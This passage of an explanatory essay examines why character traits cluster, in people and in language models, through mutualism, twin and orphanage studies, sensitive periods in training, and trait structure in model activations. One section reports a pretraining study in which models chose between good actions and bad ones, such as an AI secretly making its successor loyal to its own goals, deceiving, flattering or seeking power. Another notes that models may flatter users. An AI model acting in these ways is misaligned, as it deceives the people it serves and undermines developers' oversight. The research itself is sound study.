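- Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. It is the same for everyone.

The first part of the equation describes an ability that grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off at Kᵢ. The second part adds the help from other abilities. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when

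xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability therefore ends up at its own limit plus whatever the others contribute.

The equation works equally well for traits such as self-control and helpfulness, if they really do help each other. Suppose that a patient child gets more practice at helping, and that helping gives the child practice at patience, with M = 0.2 in both directions. Then

self-control = (K₁ + 0.2 × K₂) / 0.96

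helpfulness = (K₂ + 0.2 × K₁) / 0.96

| | K₁ (self-control) | K₂ (helpfulness) | Final self-control | Final helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Ben | 12 | 10 | 14.6 | 12.9 |

Ben's only natural advantage is in self-control, but he ends up more helpful than Ann too. If K₁ and K₂ are uncorrelated across children and equally spread out, the final traits correlate at

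2M / (1 + M²) = 0.4 / 1.04 = 0.38

With more traits, even very weak help can produce a general factor. If ten traits all help each other at M = 0.05, every pair correlates at about 0.21, close to the correlation Hartshorne and May found between tests of deceit. A general factor then accounts for about 29 per cent of the variation, compared with 10 per cent for uncorrelated traits, even though the ten traits' limits are unrelated.

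Mutualism also predicts that raising one trait will raise the other, which a common cause does not. In the two-trait example, a programme that raised self-control by one standard deviation would raise helpfulness by 0.2 standard deviations. This is only about half of what one might expect from the correlation of 0.38, because the correlation reflects effects in both directions.

The two traits can also affect each other unequally. If self-control increases helpfulness with a strength of 0.4 and helpfulness has no effect on self-control, the correlation is 0.37, almost the same as before, but raising self-control now improves helpfulness twice as much.

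van der Maas and colleagues show that mutualism could produce a general factor, rather than that it does. They wrote about intelligence, and the values of M above are invented. They also note that some abilities compete, since an hour spent on chess is an hour not spent on something else, but their model still produces positive correlations with a fair amount of competition in it.

### The case for shared genes and family background

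The same genes or the same home could produce low self-control at 5, school failure at 12 and a conviction at 25, without one problem leading to the next. Willems, Boesen and colleagues (2019), in *The Heritability of Self-Control*, combined earlier twin studies and found that self-control correlated on average 0.58 between identical twins and 0.28 between fraternal twins. These correlations imply a heritability of 60 per cent and no contribution from the shared home. Heritability was similar for both sexes and across ages, but higher when parents rated their children than when children rated themselves or researchers observed them.

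Adjusting for social class does little to answer this objection, because children inherit genes in rich and poor families alike. The Dunedin team's stronger evidence comes from the E-Risk study, which follows twins born in England and Wales in 1994 and 1995. The team compared the twins within about 500 fraternal pairs. The twin who had less self-control at age 5 was more likely at 12 to have started smoking, to be doing badly at school and to behave antisocially. Moffitt reports that the team also adjusted for differences in birth weight and IQ. The twins shared their parents, their neighbourhood and nearly always their school, so none of these explains the difference between them.

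Genes could still explain the result, because fraternal twins differ genetically. On Willems and colleagues' averages, differences within fraternal pairs make up 1 − 0.28 = 0.72 of the total variation in self-control. Half of the genetic variation, or 0.30 of the total, lies within pairs, so genes account for about 0.30 / 0.72 = 42 per cent of those differences. Comparing fraternal twins is therefore a good test of whether family background explains the result, but it only partly tests whether the same genes influence both self-control and the outcomes. Comparing identical twins would remove the genetic differences as well.

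Boisvert, Wright and colleagues, in *Genetic and Environmental Overlap between Low Self-Control and Delinquency*, studied American twins and found that both low self-control and offending depended on genes and on experiences that twins do not share. *Genetic and contextual risks and developmental mechanisms underlying childhood aggression* reports a cascade in which aggression in middle childhood predicted antisocial behaviour in adolescence, which in turn predicted arrests in early adulthood. These links remained after the researchers included a measure of disadvantage and polygenic scores, which are calculated from DNA. But polygenic scores capture only a small part of the genetic influence on behaviour, so this is a weak test of whether genes explain the links. In the same study, childhood dysregulation, a trait close to poor self-control, did not predict later antisocial behaviour once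 aggression was in the model, much as in Christchurch.

Shared genes and cascades are also compatible. If genes make a child impulsive and impulsiveness leads to school failure, the same genes will correlate with both. In the mutualism example, if separate sets of genes influenced the limits K₁ and K₂, the final traits would still have a genetic correlation of 0.38. Defoe, Khurana and colleagues (2022) describe a theory that combines the two explanations in *Cascades From Early Adolescent Impulsivity to Late Adolescent Antisocial Personality Disorder*. In this theory, a general tendency to impulsiveness leads to both drinking and antisocial behaviour in early adolescence, and these problems, rather than the impulsiveness itself, then lead to alcohol use disorder and antisocial personality disorder.

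Researchers can tell how much of the association is causal by changing self-control and seeing what else changes. Richmond-Rakerd and colleagues cite early-childhood programmes that improved self-control and also benefited education, work and health, even where they did not raise intelligence. This is better evidence for a cascade than any correlation, though a programme that teaches children patience may teach them other things too. The size of the effects also varies a lot with the type of programme. Childhood self-control probably has some influence on adult life, but less than the difference between 43 and 13 per cent with a criminal record suggests.

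### Growing up among people who react

A cascade requires traits that develop over time, so that an early difference can affect later traits. Mutualism also requires traits that strengthen each other while they are still developing. The first difference between children can come from genes, upbringing or luck.

Most of the steps in Dodge's chain also depend on other people, whose responses to one of a child's traits alter the child's other traits. Moffitt's team asked the teachers of the 12-year-old E-Risk twins how much effort each child took. Children who had shown less self-control at 5 needed more reminders, encouragement and one-to-one attention, and teachers found them more frustrating to work with. If adults and classmates treated an impulsive child like any other, the child might still grow up to spend too much or smoke, but the impulsiveness could no longer lead to violence by causing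 parents to stop supervising and classmates to stay away.

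## Romanian orphanages and training order: does early experience fix later traits

In the Dunedin study, poor self-control at age 5 could still matter at 45 partly because its consequences had 40 years to build up. Early experience may also matter because a young brain is easier to change. A sensitive period is a stage of development when an experience has larger or more lasting effects than it would at other times.

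A savings account illustrates the difference. At 5 per cent interest, £100 deposited at age 20 grows to about £704 by age 60, while £100 deposited at 40 grows to £265. The earlier deposit grows more because it has more time, whereas a sensitive period would be like a higher interest rate for the young.

Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, follow the neurobiologist Eric Knudsen in using "critical period" only for cases where an experience is essential and missing it does permanent damage. Ducklings, for example, learn to follow whatever moves in front of them soon after they hatch, and cannot learn it later. Human infants probably have only a sensitive period for attachment to their caregivers, because a child who doesn't form an attachment at the usual time can still partly recover. Sensitive periods also differ between abilities, so which traits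 a hardship affects may depend on the child's age.

If pretraining were a sensitive period for language models, it might settle much of a model's character before developers began to fine-tune it.

### Foster care by lottery

Children who leave an orphanage early may differ from those who stay, for instance because adoptive families choose the healthiest. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project, which began in April 2001, avoided this problem by assigning children at random. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* reports that the researchers recruited 136 children aged 6 to 31 months (average 22) from six institutions in Bucharest. None had a known genetic syndrome or fetal alcohol syndrome. The researchers drew names from a hat to decide who would go to foster families they had trained and who would remain in their usual care. They also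 recruited 72 children who had always lived with their own families.

Random assignment put 68 children in each group, but not all of them stayed in their assigned care. *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base Knowledge among Adolescents* notes that some foster placements ended early and some children in usual care later moved to families. These changes made the two groups' lives more alike, so comparing the groups as originally assigned probably understates the benefit of foster care.

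In *Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children*, Nelson, Zeanah and colleagues (2007) tested the children's intelligence at 54 months. Average IQ was 73 in the usual-care group, 81 in the foster-care group and 109 among children who had never lived in an institution. Within the foster-care group, children placed before about age two scored highest.

| Age at placement in foster care | Average IQ at 54 months |
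|---|---|
| Under 18 months | 84.8 |
| 18 to 24 months | 86.7 |
| 24 to 30 months | 78.1 |
| Over 30 months | 71.5 |

Children placed before 24 months were also more likely to form secure attachments to their new caregivers. Early recordings of electrical activity in the brain showed a similar pattern. According to *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care*, the foster-care group still had an advantage in one frequency band at age 12, but in a higher band only the foster children who had remained in good homes did. So the quality of later care mattered as well as when it began.

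Foster care reduced emotional problems, but early placement brought no clear extra benefit. At 54 months, 22 per cent of the foster-care group had a disorder such as anxiety or depression, compared with 44 per cent of the usual-care group. Foster care had little effect on attention and conduct problems.

### Age at placement or time in an institution?

The lottery decided which children went to foster care, but not their age at placement. Most of the children had entered an institution as babies, so those placed later had also spent longer there. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* points out that this makes it hard to separate the effect of timing from the effect of duration. Children placed later also had less time to recover before they were tested.

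Suppose that each harmful month in an institution costs a child one IQ point. On one account every month is harmful, and on the other only months before age two are. The losses in this invented example would be:

| Age while in the institution | Every month is harmful | Only months before age two are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Birth to 12 months | 12 | 12 |
| Birth to 24 months | 24 | 24 |
| Birth to 36 months | 36 | 24 |
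| 24 to 36 months | 12 | 0 |

The accounts make the same prediction for any child who leaves an institution by age two. Children who first entered one after that age would provide the clearest test, but studies of orphanages include few of them.

The English and Romanian Adoptees study, which follows Romanian children adopted by families in England, has the same difficulty. *Early childhood deprivation and the impact of negative life events* reports that children who spent less than six months in an institution were largely unaffected, while those who spent longer had markedly more problems at every age. Either deprivation is harmful only after about six months of age, or it must last about six months to cause harm.

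The adoptees' problems also tend to occur together. They include symptoms of autism, inattention and overactivity, low IQ and overfamiliarity with strangers. If deprivation is the only link between these problems, a later treatment might help with one and not affect the others. *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems* found that therapy or special educational support in childhood was associated with improvement across most of the cluster, after accounting for the length of deprivation. This suggests that the early damage was not final. But the help was not randomly assigned, and "professional help" covers several kinds of treatment, so the study does not show that improving one problem improved the others.

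### Blurred pictures

Timing and duration are easy to separate in an artificial neural network, because a researcher can train the same network many times and vary only the timing or only the duration. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a network to recognise objects in small photographs that were blurred at first, much as a cataract would blur them. After removing the blur, they always trained the network for another 160 passes through the sharp photographs, so a network that started with blur got as much normal training as one that did not.

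If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never caught up, and its error rate was up to three times as high. In another experiment, the blur always lasted 40 passes and the recovery time was always the same, but the starting point varied. The blur did the most damage during the early phase of rapid learning and little or none later, so this is a real sensitive period.

Training on upside-down photographs left no lasting effect, and replacing the photographs with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but wrongly learns from blurred ones that photographs contain no fine detail.

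To see what had changed inside the network, they estimated how strongly its output depends on each connection. If a connection's strength changes slightly, then

change in output ≈ F × (change in strength)²

where F, the Fisher information, is large for connections that matter a lot. Total F rose quickly early in training and then fell, even as accuracy went on improving slowly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. When the blur ended early, the network could still come to rely more on its middle layers, which handle detail. When it ended late, those layers remained underdeveloped.

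Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, found similar effects in much simpler networks, which only multiply and add. In a network with two parallel pathways, like two eyes, blocking one pathway early in training made the other learn everything, while blocking it late had almost no effect. The network as a whole still learned the same task in both cases, so early training can change how a network performs a task without affecting whether it learns it.

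In a second experiment, Kleinman and colleagues trained networks to fill in missing numbers in a 100-by-100 table. The task is like predicting how 100 people would rate 100 films from some of their ratings, which might depend on ten underlying patterns of taste or only five. Networks that first trained for a long time on a ten-pattern table were worse at completing a five-pattern table when they saw only 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. The earlier training made no difference when they saw 3,000 or 4,000 entries. Starting with a simpler table did no harm.

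With few entries, many completions fit the data, and earlier training influences which one the network reaches. Fewer completions fit as entries are added. Fine-tuning a language model on very few examples resembles having few entries. Fifty honest answers, the number Hunter and colleagues used per trait, provide little information about how generous or patient the model should be, so pretraining may determine much of that. This is only an analogy, since nobody has shown that character traits behave like film ratings in this respect.

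### First and second languages

People who begin a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who start early. Adults who emigrate seldom forget their first language completely, but young children can. One study found that Korean children adopted by French families no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for as long as eight years.

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models show the same two patterns. They trained small models on either German or Finnish and on English, with 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per language. Some models saw both languages from the start, while others finished the first before beginning the second.

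Unlike people, models that started the second language late learned it at least as well as models that had seen both from the beginning, but they rapidly forgot almost all of the first language once training on it stopped. Training eight times as long on each language before switching did not protect the first one, but continuing to mix it into the training text did.

The researchers could produce a more human pattern by making the models harder to change after the first language. They trained them to minimise

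error on the second language + λ × penalty for changing connections important to the first

Raising λ preserved more of the first language and made the second harder to learn. Constantinescu and colleagues conclude that successful learning does not by itself create a critical period. Their results are only weak evidence that human critical periods depend on the brain's maturation, because models differ from people in many other ways.

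These findings seem to conflict with the blurring experiments, but blur hides detail that the network will need later, while German text hides nothing that a model needs for English, since both languages have words, grammar and topics. Early training probably does lasting damage when it prevents a network from developing something that later training relies on. Otherwise, the network can still learn the new material, but it may forget what it learned first.

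### Stories about AI, early and late

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text affects a trait closer to character. They pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, changing only the text about AI. They asked each version to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of situations. For example, an AI designing its successor could give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Other situations involved flattery, deception and seeking power.

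Two of the versions were also trained on invented news articles, stories and research papers about AI systems, which made up about 1 per cent of their training text. These documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, based on articles, but not the situations in a second set, based on textbooks. The table shows how often each version chose the bad action before fine-tuning.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
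|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four versions then received the same fine-tuning. When the models were also prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the bad action 9 per cent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 per cent for the version pretrained on ordinary text. Pretraining can therefore affect a model's behaviour even after fine-tuning, but it did not protect these models against emergent misalignment.

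This does not make pretraining a sensitive period. Tice and colleagues also trained a version that saw the good documents only in the last 1 per cent of training before fine-tuning, and saw about a tenth as many of them. After fine-tuning, this version chose the bad action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for the version that had the documents throughout. Before fine-tuning, documents added later had a larger effect. If early text shaped character more strongly than late text, they should have had a smaller one.

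After fine-tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can target bad behaviour more easily once a model has learned to represent it. They trained only one model per condition and used questions with two answers, so small differences may not mean much. But a fall from 45 to 9 per cent is hard to attribute to chance.

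Small amounts of late text can also shift a model's answers to personality questionnaires. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued pretraining Meta's Llama-3-8B on 11 mixtures of text, with names such as "Literary Classicist" and "Legal Analyst". They took about 69 million tokens from each text collection, while the model's original pretraining had used about 15 trillion. The resulting models had different Big Five scores. Wang and colleagues link higher extraversion to text with more commands. But legal, literary and scientific texts differ in many other ways, so the commands may not be the cause. A model may also score as extraverted because it has picked up a style of writing, without behaving differently outside the questionnaire.

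### Does longer pretraining make traits harder to change?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that longer pretraining can make models more fragile. If pretraining worked like a human critical period, it should make them more rigid instead. The researchers fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a small open model, saved at different points in pretraining. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was up to 3 per cent worse at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before.

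Springer and colleagues also added random noise to the parameters of even smaller models, and the same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. In their mathematical account, a model learns more features of the data during longer pretraining, and later changes can disturb each one. Developers can limit the damage by fine-tuning more gently, but the model may then learn less of what they want to teach it. The effect did not appear in a model with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens. These tests also measured ability rather than character.

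Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that fine-tuned models tend to drift back towards their pretrained behaviour. They saved copies of models at several stages of fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and vice versa. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones was easier in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes only barely.

In another test, they trained models to write positive film reviews, then trained them on a smaller number of negative ones. The more positive reviews a model had been trained on, the faster it lost its positivity and the more negative it ended up. The initial drop was sharper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, the negative reviews themselves pushed the models away from positivity, so a fast drop is not clear evidence of a pull towards pretraining. It could also reflect the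 fragility that Springer and colleagues found.

Ji and colleagues explain the drift by the amount of data. In their theory, when further training disturbs a model,

size of a dataset × loss of fit to that dataset ≈ constant

The theory predicts that if a model had 100 times as much pretraining data as fine-tuning data, further training would damage what it learned in fine-tuning about 100 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. The theory treats all the data as a single pool, so this prediction doesn't depend on which data came first.

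### Is pretraining a childhood?

The comparison with childhood is partly right, because later training builds on what is already there. A few fine-tuning examples don't determine all of a model's behaviour, so the rest has to come from what it learned earlier, and Tice's models gave very different answers after identical fine-tuning. Order can matter too, as it did for the blurred photographs and the forgotten first languages.

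Pretraining seems to influence models mostly because there is so much of it. It supplied about 99 per cent of the text that Tice's models were trained on, whereas childhood is less than a quarter of most lives. When Constantinescu and colleagues trained a model on one language and then on an equal amount of another, the second displaced the first. By contrast, a person who moves to another country at 30 may speak the new language for 50 years and still speak their first language better.

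A language model's parameters also do not become harder to change with age unless developers make them so, for example by adding a penalty like λ or by taking smaller steps late in training. Developers can move text about good character to the end of pretraining, mix old text into fine-tuning so that the model does not forget it, or restart from a saved copy. The Bucharest researchers, by contrast, could change where a two-year-old lived but could not change the child's first year.

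Early experience can make traits correlate across people only if people have different early experiences. The adoptees' problems occur together because some children spent years in an institution and others only weeks. Models pretrained on much the same web text differ far less in their early training, and each is trained on text about both neglected and loved children. A model could therefore learn from its text that neglect and its effects go together, without being neglected itself.

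## From trait words to model activations: the trait structure that language carries

A language model could learn which traits go together from its training text, even though none of the causes that link them in people act on the model. Psychologists have long treated language as a record of personality. According to the lexical hypothesis, people develop words for the personality differences they find important, and the most important ones usually get a single word. English has "stingy", for example, but no everyday word for someone who is punctual only on weekdays.

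### From dictionaries to the Big Five

In 1884 the scientist Francis Galton went through parts of the index of Roget's Thesaurus and estimated that it contained at least a thousand words for character. Each had its own shade of meaning but overlapped heavily with others. He also warned against treating courage or sociability as separate entities, because the moral faculties are "never singly in action".

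In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert searched a much larger dictionary, of roughly 400,000 words, and found 17,953 that describe personality or behaviour. They classed 4,504 of these as names of lasting traits, such as "aggressive" and "sociable". The rest were words for passing moods, words for judging a person's worth, and words that fitted no other category. The sorting was partly arbitrary, since independent judges agreed only about 47 per cent of the time.

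To find out which traits go together, psychologists asked people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on a list of trait words, then correlated the ratings. *Big-Five Model* (2023) gives an example from research done before computers. Acquaintances who rated someone as talkative also tended to rate that person as enthusiastic, so the two ratings were highly correlated.

Factor analysis looks for a few dimensions that can reproduce all these correlations. As with the honesty tests, if there is only one factor, the correlation between two words is the product of their loadings. If there are several uncorrelated factors, the products for each factor add up. Here are two invented solutions for the same four words:

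| | Solution A: factor 1 | Solution A: factor 2 | Solution B: factor 1 | Solution B: factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Sympathetic | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Organised | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 | −0.42 |
| Hard-working | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.57 | −0.28 |

In solution A, "kind" and "sympathetic" correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58, while "kind" and "organised" correlate at only 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.22. A psychologist would probably call the factors agreeableness and conscientiousness. Solution B gives the same correlations, but its first factor is general goodness and its second separates warm people from diligent ones. The ratings can't show which description is right. Psychologists usually prefer solutions like A, in which each word belongs mainly to one factor, because the factors are easier to name.

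Louis Thurstone found in 1934 that a few factors could account for ratings on 60 adjectives. As Lewis Goldberg recounts in *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits* (1993), Thurstone took this as a sign that describing personality scientifically might not be hopelessly complex. Raymond Cattell then began his own search with a list of about 4,500 trait terms. Later researchers, including Warren Norman and Goldberg, arrived at the Big Five.

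The factors depend a lot on which words researchers include. Peabody and Goldberg thought the choice of words influenced the result by far the most. In *Effects of Variable Selection on the Factor Structure of Person Descriptors*, Saucier (1997) had 15 judges sort 500 familiar English words for describing people into dispositions, temporary states, social evaluations and physical appearance. The Big Five appeared reliably when he analysed the words for dispositions.

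The number of factors found also varies by language. According to *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies*, the earliest studies found versions of the Big Five in Dutch, English and German, but studies of Hungarian, Italian and French pointed to six factors. The six-trait HEXACO scheme came out of such research.

### Actual, perceived and semantic covariation

Trait words can go together in three different senses, which studies of language models often mix up:

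- **Actual covariation:** people who have one trait really do tend to have the other.
- **Perceived covariation:** people believe that the traits go together.
- **Semantic covariation:** the words resemble each other in meaning, as "talkative" and "chatty" do.

Suppose people think quiet students are clever, but quiet students are no cleverer than others. Quietness and cleverness would then covary in perception but not in reality, and no dictionary would link the two words.

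Ratings of real people are mainly meant to capture actual covariation, but the other two kinds can affect them, for instance if a rater who likes someone gives them high marks for every virtue. The wording of questionnaire items is also strongly related to how people's answers correlate. *semanticfa* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Hommel and Arslan trained a language model to predict correlations between questionnaire items from their text alone. On new items, its predictions correlated 0.59 with the actual correlations between items and 0.84 with those between whole scales, after adjustment for sampling error.

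People may answer similar-sounding questions similarly regardless of their own traits. One theory of surveys holds that the meanings of the questions largely determine how the answers correlate. But languages may also have developed overlapping words for traits that occur together, in which case the wording would carry information about how traits covary in people.

### What word meanings reveal by themselves

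If word meanings contained the whole structure of personality, a computer should recover the Big Five from adjectives alone, without any ratings. Bouguettaya and Stuart (2025), in *Machine learning methods fail to provide cohesive atheoretical construction of personality traits*, tried this with 2,818 trait adjectives. They used a language model to turn each adjective into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar words get similar lists. They then used a standard algorithm to sort the words into six groups.

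The groups did not resemble the Big Five. The tightest group contained "unlovable", "unattractive", "incompetent", "unintelligent" and "unlikable", which share little beyond being insults that begin with a negative prefix. Bouguettaya and Stuart repeated the analysis with adjectives from a million Reddit comments and mostly found a group of general descriptions and a group of negative emotions. When they sorted 300 questionnaire items instead, they recovered all of the Big Five except extraversion.

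This evidence concerns only semantic covariation, and the method may partly explain the result. The algorithm puts every word in exactly one group, but a word can load on several personality factors. Bouguettaya and Stuart acknowledge that personality may not form the kind of groups the algorithm can detect. They also cite two attempts that were more successful. Cutler and Condon (2023) recovered agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion from language, but not neuroticism or openness. Van der Linden and colleagues (2025) found a large general factor that ran from socially desirable to undesirable traits.

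Word meanings therefore seem to carry a strong distinction between good and bad people, along with some of the finer trait structure. A model that had learned only the distinction between good and bad might treat all virtues as a single trait.

### Impressions of fictional characters

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's internal workings also contain the finer structure. The human data came from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters, such as Hermione Granger, on scales from 1 to 100 between opposite descriptions, such as "cowardly" and "brave". About 3.4 million people had contributed 77 million ratings.

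After removing unsuitable scales, such as those about hair colour, Geng and colleagues had 414 traits and 2,000 characters, with a median of 26 ratings for each pairing of trait and character. They averaged these ratings and correlated every trait with every other across characters. If people rate the same characters as brave and loyal, the two traits correlate highly.

For the model side, they used Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chatbot from the Chinese company Alibaba. They measured its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. For each trait, they did the following:

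1. They picked the five characters with the highest ratings and the five with the lowest.
2. They told the model to play one of these characters, for example Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and asked what it would do in each of ten situations. They collected three answers per situation.
3. A second model scored how strongly each answer expressed the trait, and they kept only the clear cases.
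4. They averaged the activations, 3,584 numbers from one stage of the model's computation, separately for the two ends of the scale. Subtracting one average from the other gave a direction for the trait.

This worked for 385 traits. Two traits count as similar in the model if their directions are similar, just as two traits count as similar in the ratings if the same characters score high on both. The researchers then compared the two tables with a Mantel correlation, which is an ordinary correlation calculated over pairs of traits:

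Mantel r = correlation, over all 73,920 pairs of traits, between the human value and the model value

The correlation was 0.77. Geng and colleagues shuffled the trait labels 10,000 times, and no shuffled table produced a correlation close to that. Some of the match could come from near-synonyms, which any model that has learned English should treat as similar. When they removed pairs within groups of traits that people rate almost identically, the correlation fell only to 0.71.

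A Mantel correlation measures how similar the patterns in two tables are, not how close their numbers are in size. If the model's values were all twice the human ones, the Mantel correlation would still be 1. We therefore can't conclude from a correlation of 0.77 that the model links honesty and kindness as strongly as people do.

The character names may also have raised the correlation. Qwen was probably trained on a lot of text about the famous characters the volunteers rated, so the match could partly reflect what people have written about individual characters such as Baelish. On a set of 220 traits, the correlation was 0.78 with names and trait descriptions but 0.64 with trait descriptions alone. The lower figure is better evidence about traits in general, but the set omits 18 of 54 morally loaded scales because the model often failed to act out harmful traits without a character to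 play.

Two axes accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in the model's trait directions. The first (37 per cent) separated knowledgeable, precise and diligent characters from ignorant, vague and lazy ones. The second (22 per cent) separated warm, kind and forgiving characters from cold, cruel and vengeful ones. In 1968, psychologists found similar intellectual and social dimensions in people's judgements of trait words.

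These axes are at right angles, so a trait along one gives little information about a trait along the other. If the model's behaviour follows this geometry, making it more diligent would not necessarily make it kinder, though making it more forgiving might. As with the four adjectives, one could also rotate the axes and describe the same pattern as general goodness plus a contrast between warmth and competence.

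Geng and colleagues say the ratings measure shared impressions rather than characters' true dispositions, so their study is about perceived covariation, and only among fictional characters. They tested only one model and did not test whether it uses these directions to generate text.

The directions carried over to new text. The researchers gave the model lines from films, television and books spoken by 256 characters who had not been used to build the directions. These lines rarely contain trait words. The resulting profiles correlated with volunteers' ratings at a median of 0.33 across all 385 traits. The method did badly when a character's way of speaking was misleading. For example, Aladdin's clever talk made him appear studious and disciplined.

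Models' descriptions of themselves can follow the same pattern. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 scales from the same quiz. The self-ratings of closed models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, matched how traits go together in the character ratings. Those of open models, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, were weaker and more contradictory. A model may thus represent trait relations internally without describing itself in a way that fits them. Prama and colleagues also point out that a model may describe itself as kind and still flatter its users.

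### The main axis of a chatbot's traits

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main ways in which a chatbot's possible characters differ. They had three larger models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded the models' activations. They then repeated the procedure with 240 traits. Traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm were at one end of the main trait axis, and traits such as flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other.

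Developers train assistants to have the traits at the first end, so Lu and colleagues think the axis mostly measures how much a character resembles the model's usual assistant. This fits their results for roles, where the default assistant was close to one extreme of the main axis. The axis does not simply measure moral goodness, because a calm and methodical person can also be a criminal. Its most typical traits are closer to the diligence in Geng's first axis than to the kindness in the second.

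This study also provides evidence that one intervention can change several features of a model's behaviour together. When the researchers pushed a model's activations towards the assistant end, it became more reliably helpful and harmless. When they pushed the other way, it became more willing to take on other identities, and with a stronger push it often adopted a mystical, theatrical style.

Lu and colleagues did not compare their trait axis with human data, so their results don't show whether the model's traits covary as people's do. They checked whether the axes already exist after pretraining, but only for roles in Gemma. The pretrained version gave nearly the same axes as the chatbot, but it was processing text the chatbot had written, so some of the similarity may come from the text itself.

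### Do models reproduce correlations among real people?

A model could learn people's impressions of character perfectly and still be wrong about how traits covary in the population. In *The Illusion of Debiasing*, Feng, Fang and Evans (2026) compared three models' questionnaire answers with people's self-reports. They told each model to be high or low on each HEXACO trait, or left the trait unspecified, in many combinations, and then gave it a 100-item questionnaire. The self-reports came from 500 people, 100 each from Taiwan, Japan, Germany, Turkey and the Netherlands.

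The researchers calculated the correlations among the six traits for each model and each group of people, then correlated these tables with one another. The human groups' tables correlated with each other at 0.558. DeepSeek-V3.2's table correlated with the human data at 0.432, and that of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, at 0.056. GPT-4o-mini matched the sign of the human correlations most often of the models, 69 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent between human groups.

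The human figure sets a low ceiling because, with 100 people per group, chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.1, and many of the correlations among HEXACO traits are small. DeepSeek's result is therefore fairly close to what one could expect from another group of people, though six traits give only 15 correlations to compare.

Feng and colleagues also told models to be high or low on a single trait and measured how far their other traits moved. They compared these shifts with the differences expected from self-reports by 25,914 people. When told to be low on a trait, all three models shifted their other traits in a partly human pattern, with a similarity of about 0.55 (1 would be the same pattern and 0 an unrelated one). When the models were told to be high on a trait, the similarity fell to −0.29 for GPT-4o-mini, about zero for Llama and −0.11 for DeepSeek.

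This weakens the hope that asking a model for one virtue will also raise the others in human proportions. One possible reason is that chatbots already describe themselves as honest and agreeable, so these traits have little room to rise. An instruction also changes a model much less deeply than the training covered in the next section.

### Simulated people are too coherent

Other researchers give a model facts about a real person and ask it to answer further questions as that person would. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, used data from 272 Taiwanese students who had filled in seven questionnaires on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and personality. They gave each model a student's answers to one questionnaire and had it predict the answers to the other six.

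Larger models reproduced the human pattern better but exaggerated it. The researchers measured exaggeration with a slope, which was 0.52 for a Qwen chatbot with 0.5 billion parameters and 1.53 for one with 14 billion. At a slope of 1.53, a difference of 0.20 between two human correlations becomes about 0.31 in the model.

Part of the gap could be the fault of the human data, because careless answers and ambiguous questions weaken correlations between questionnaires. The standard correction is

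corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, for example, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.40. After this correction, the slopes of the larger models in Hsu's study were still 1.19 to 1.39. Liu and colleagues had earlier used Big Five answers to predict nine other questionnaires and found corrected slopes close to 1, so the amount of exaggeration is still uncertain.

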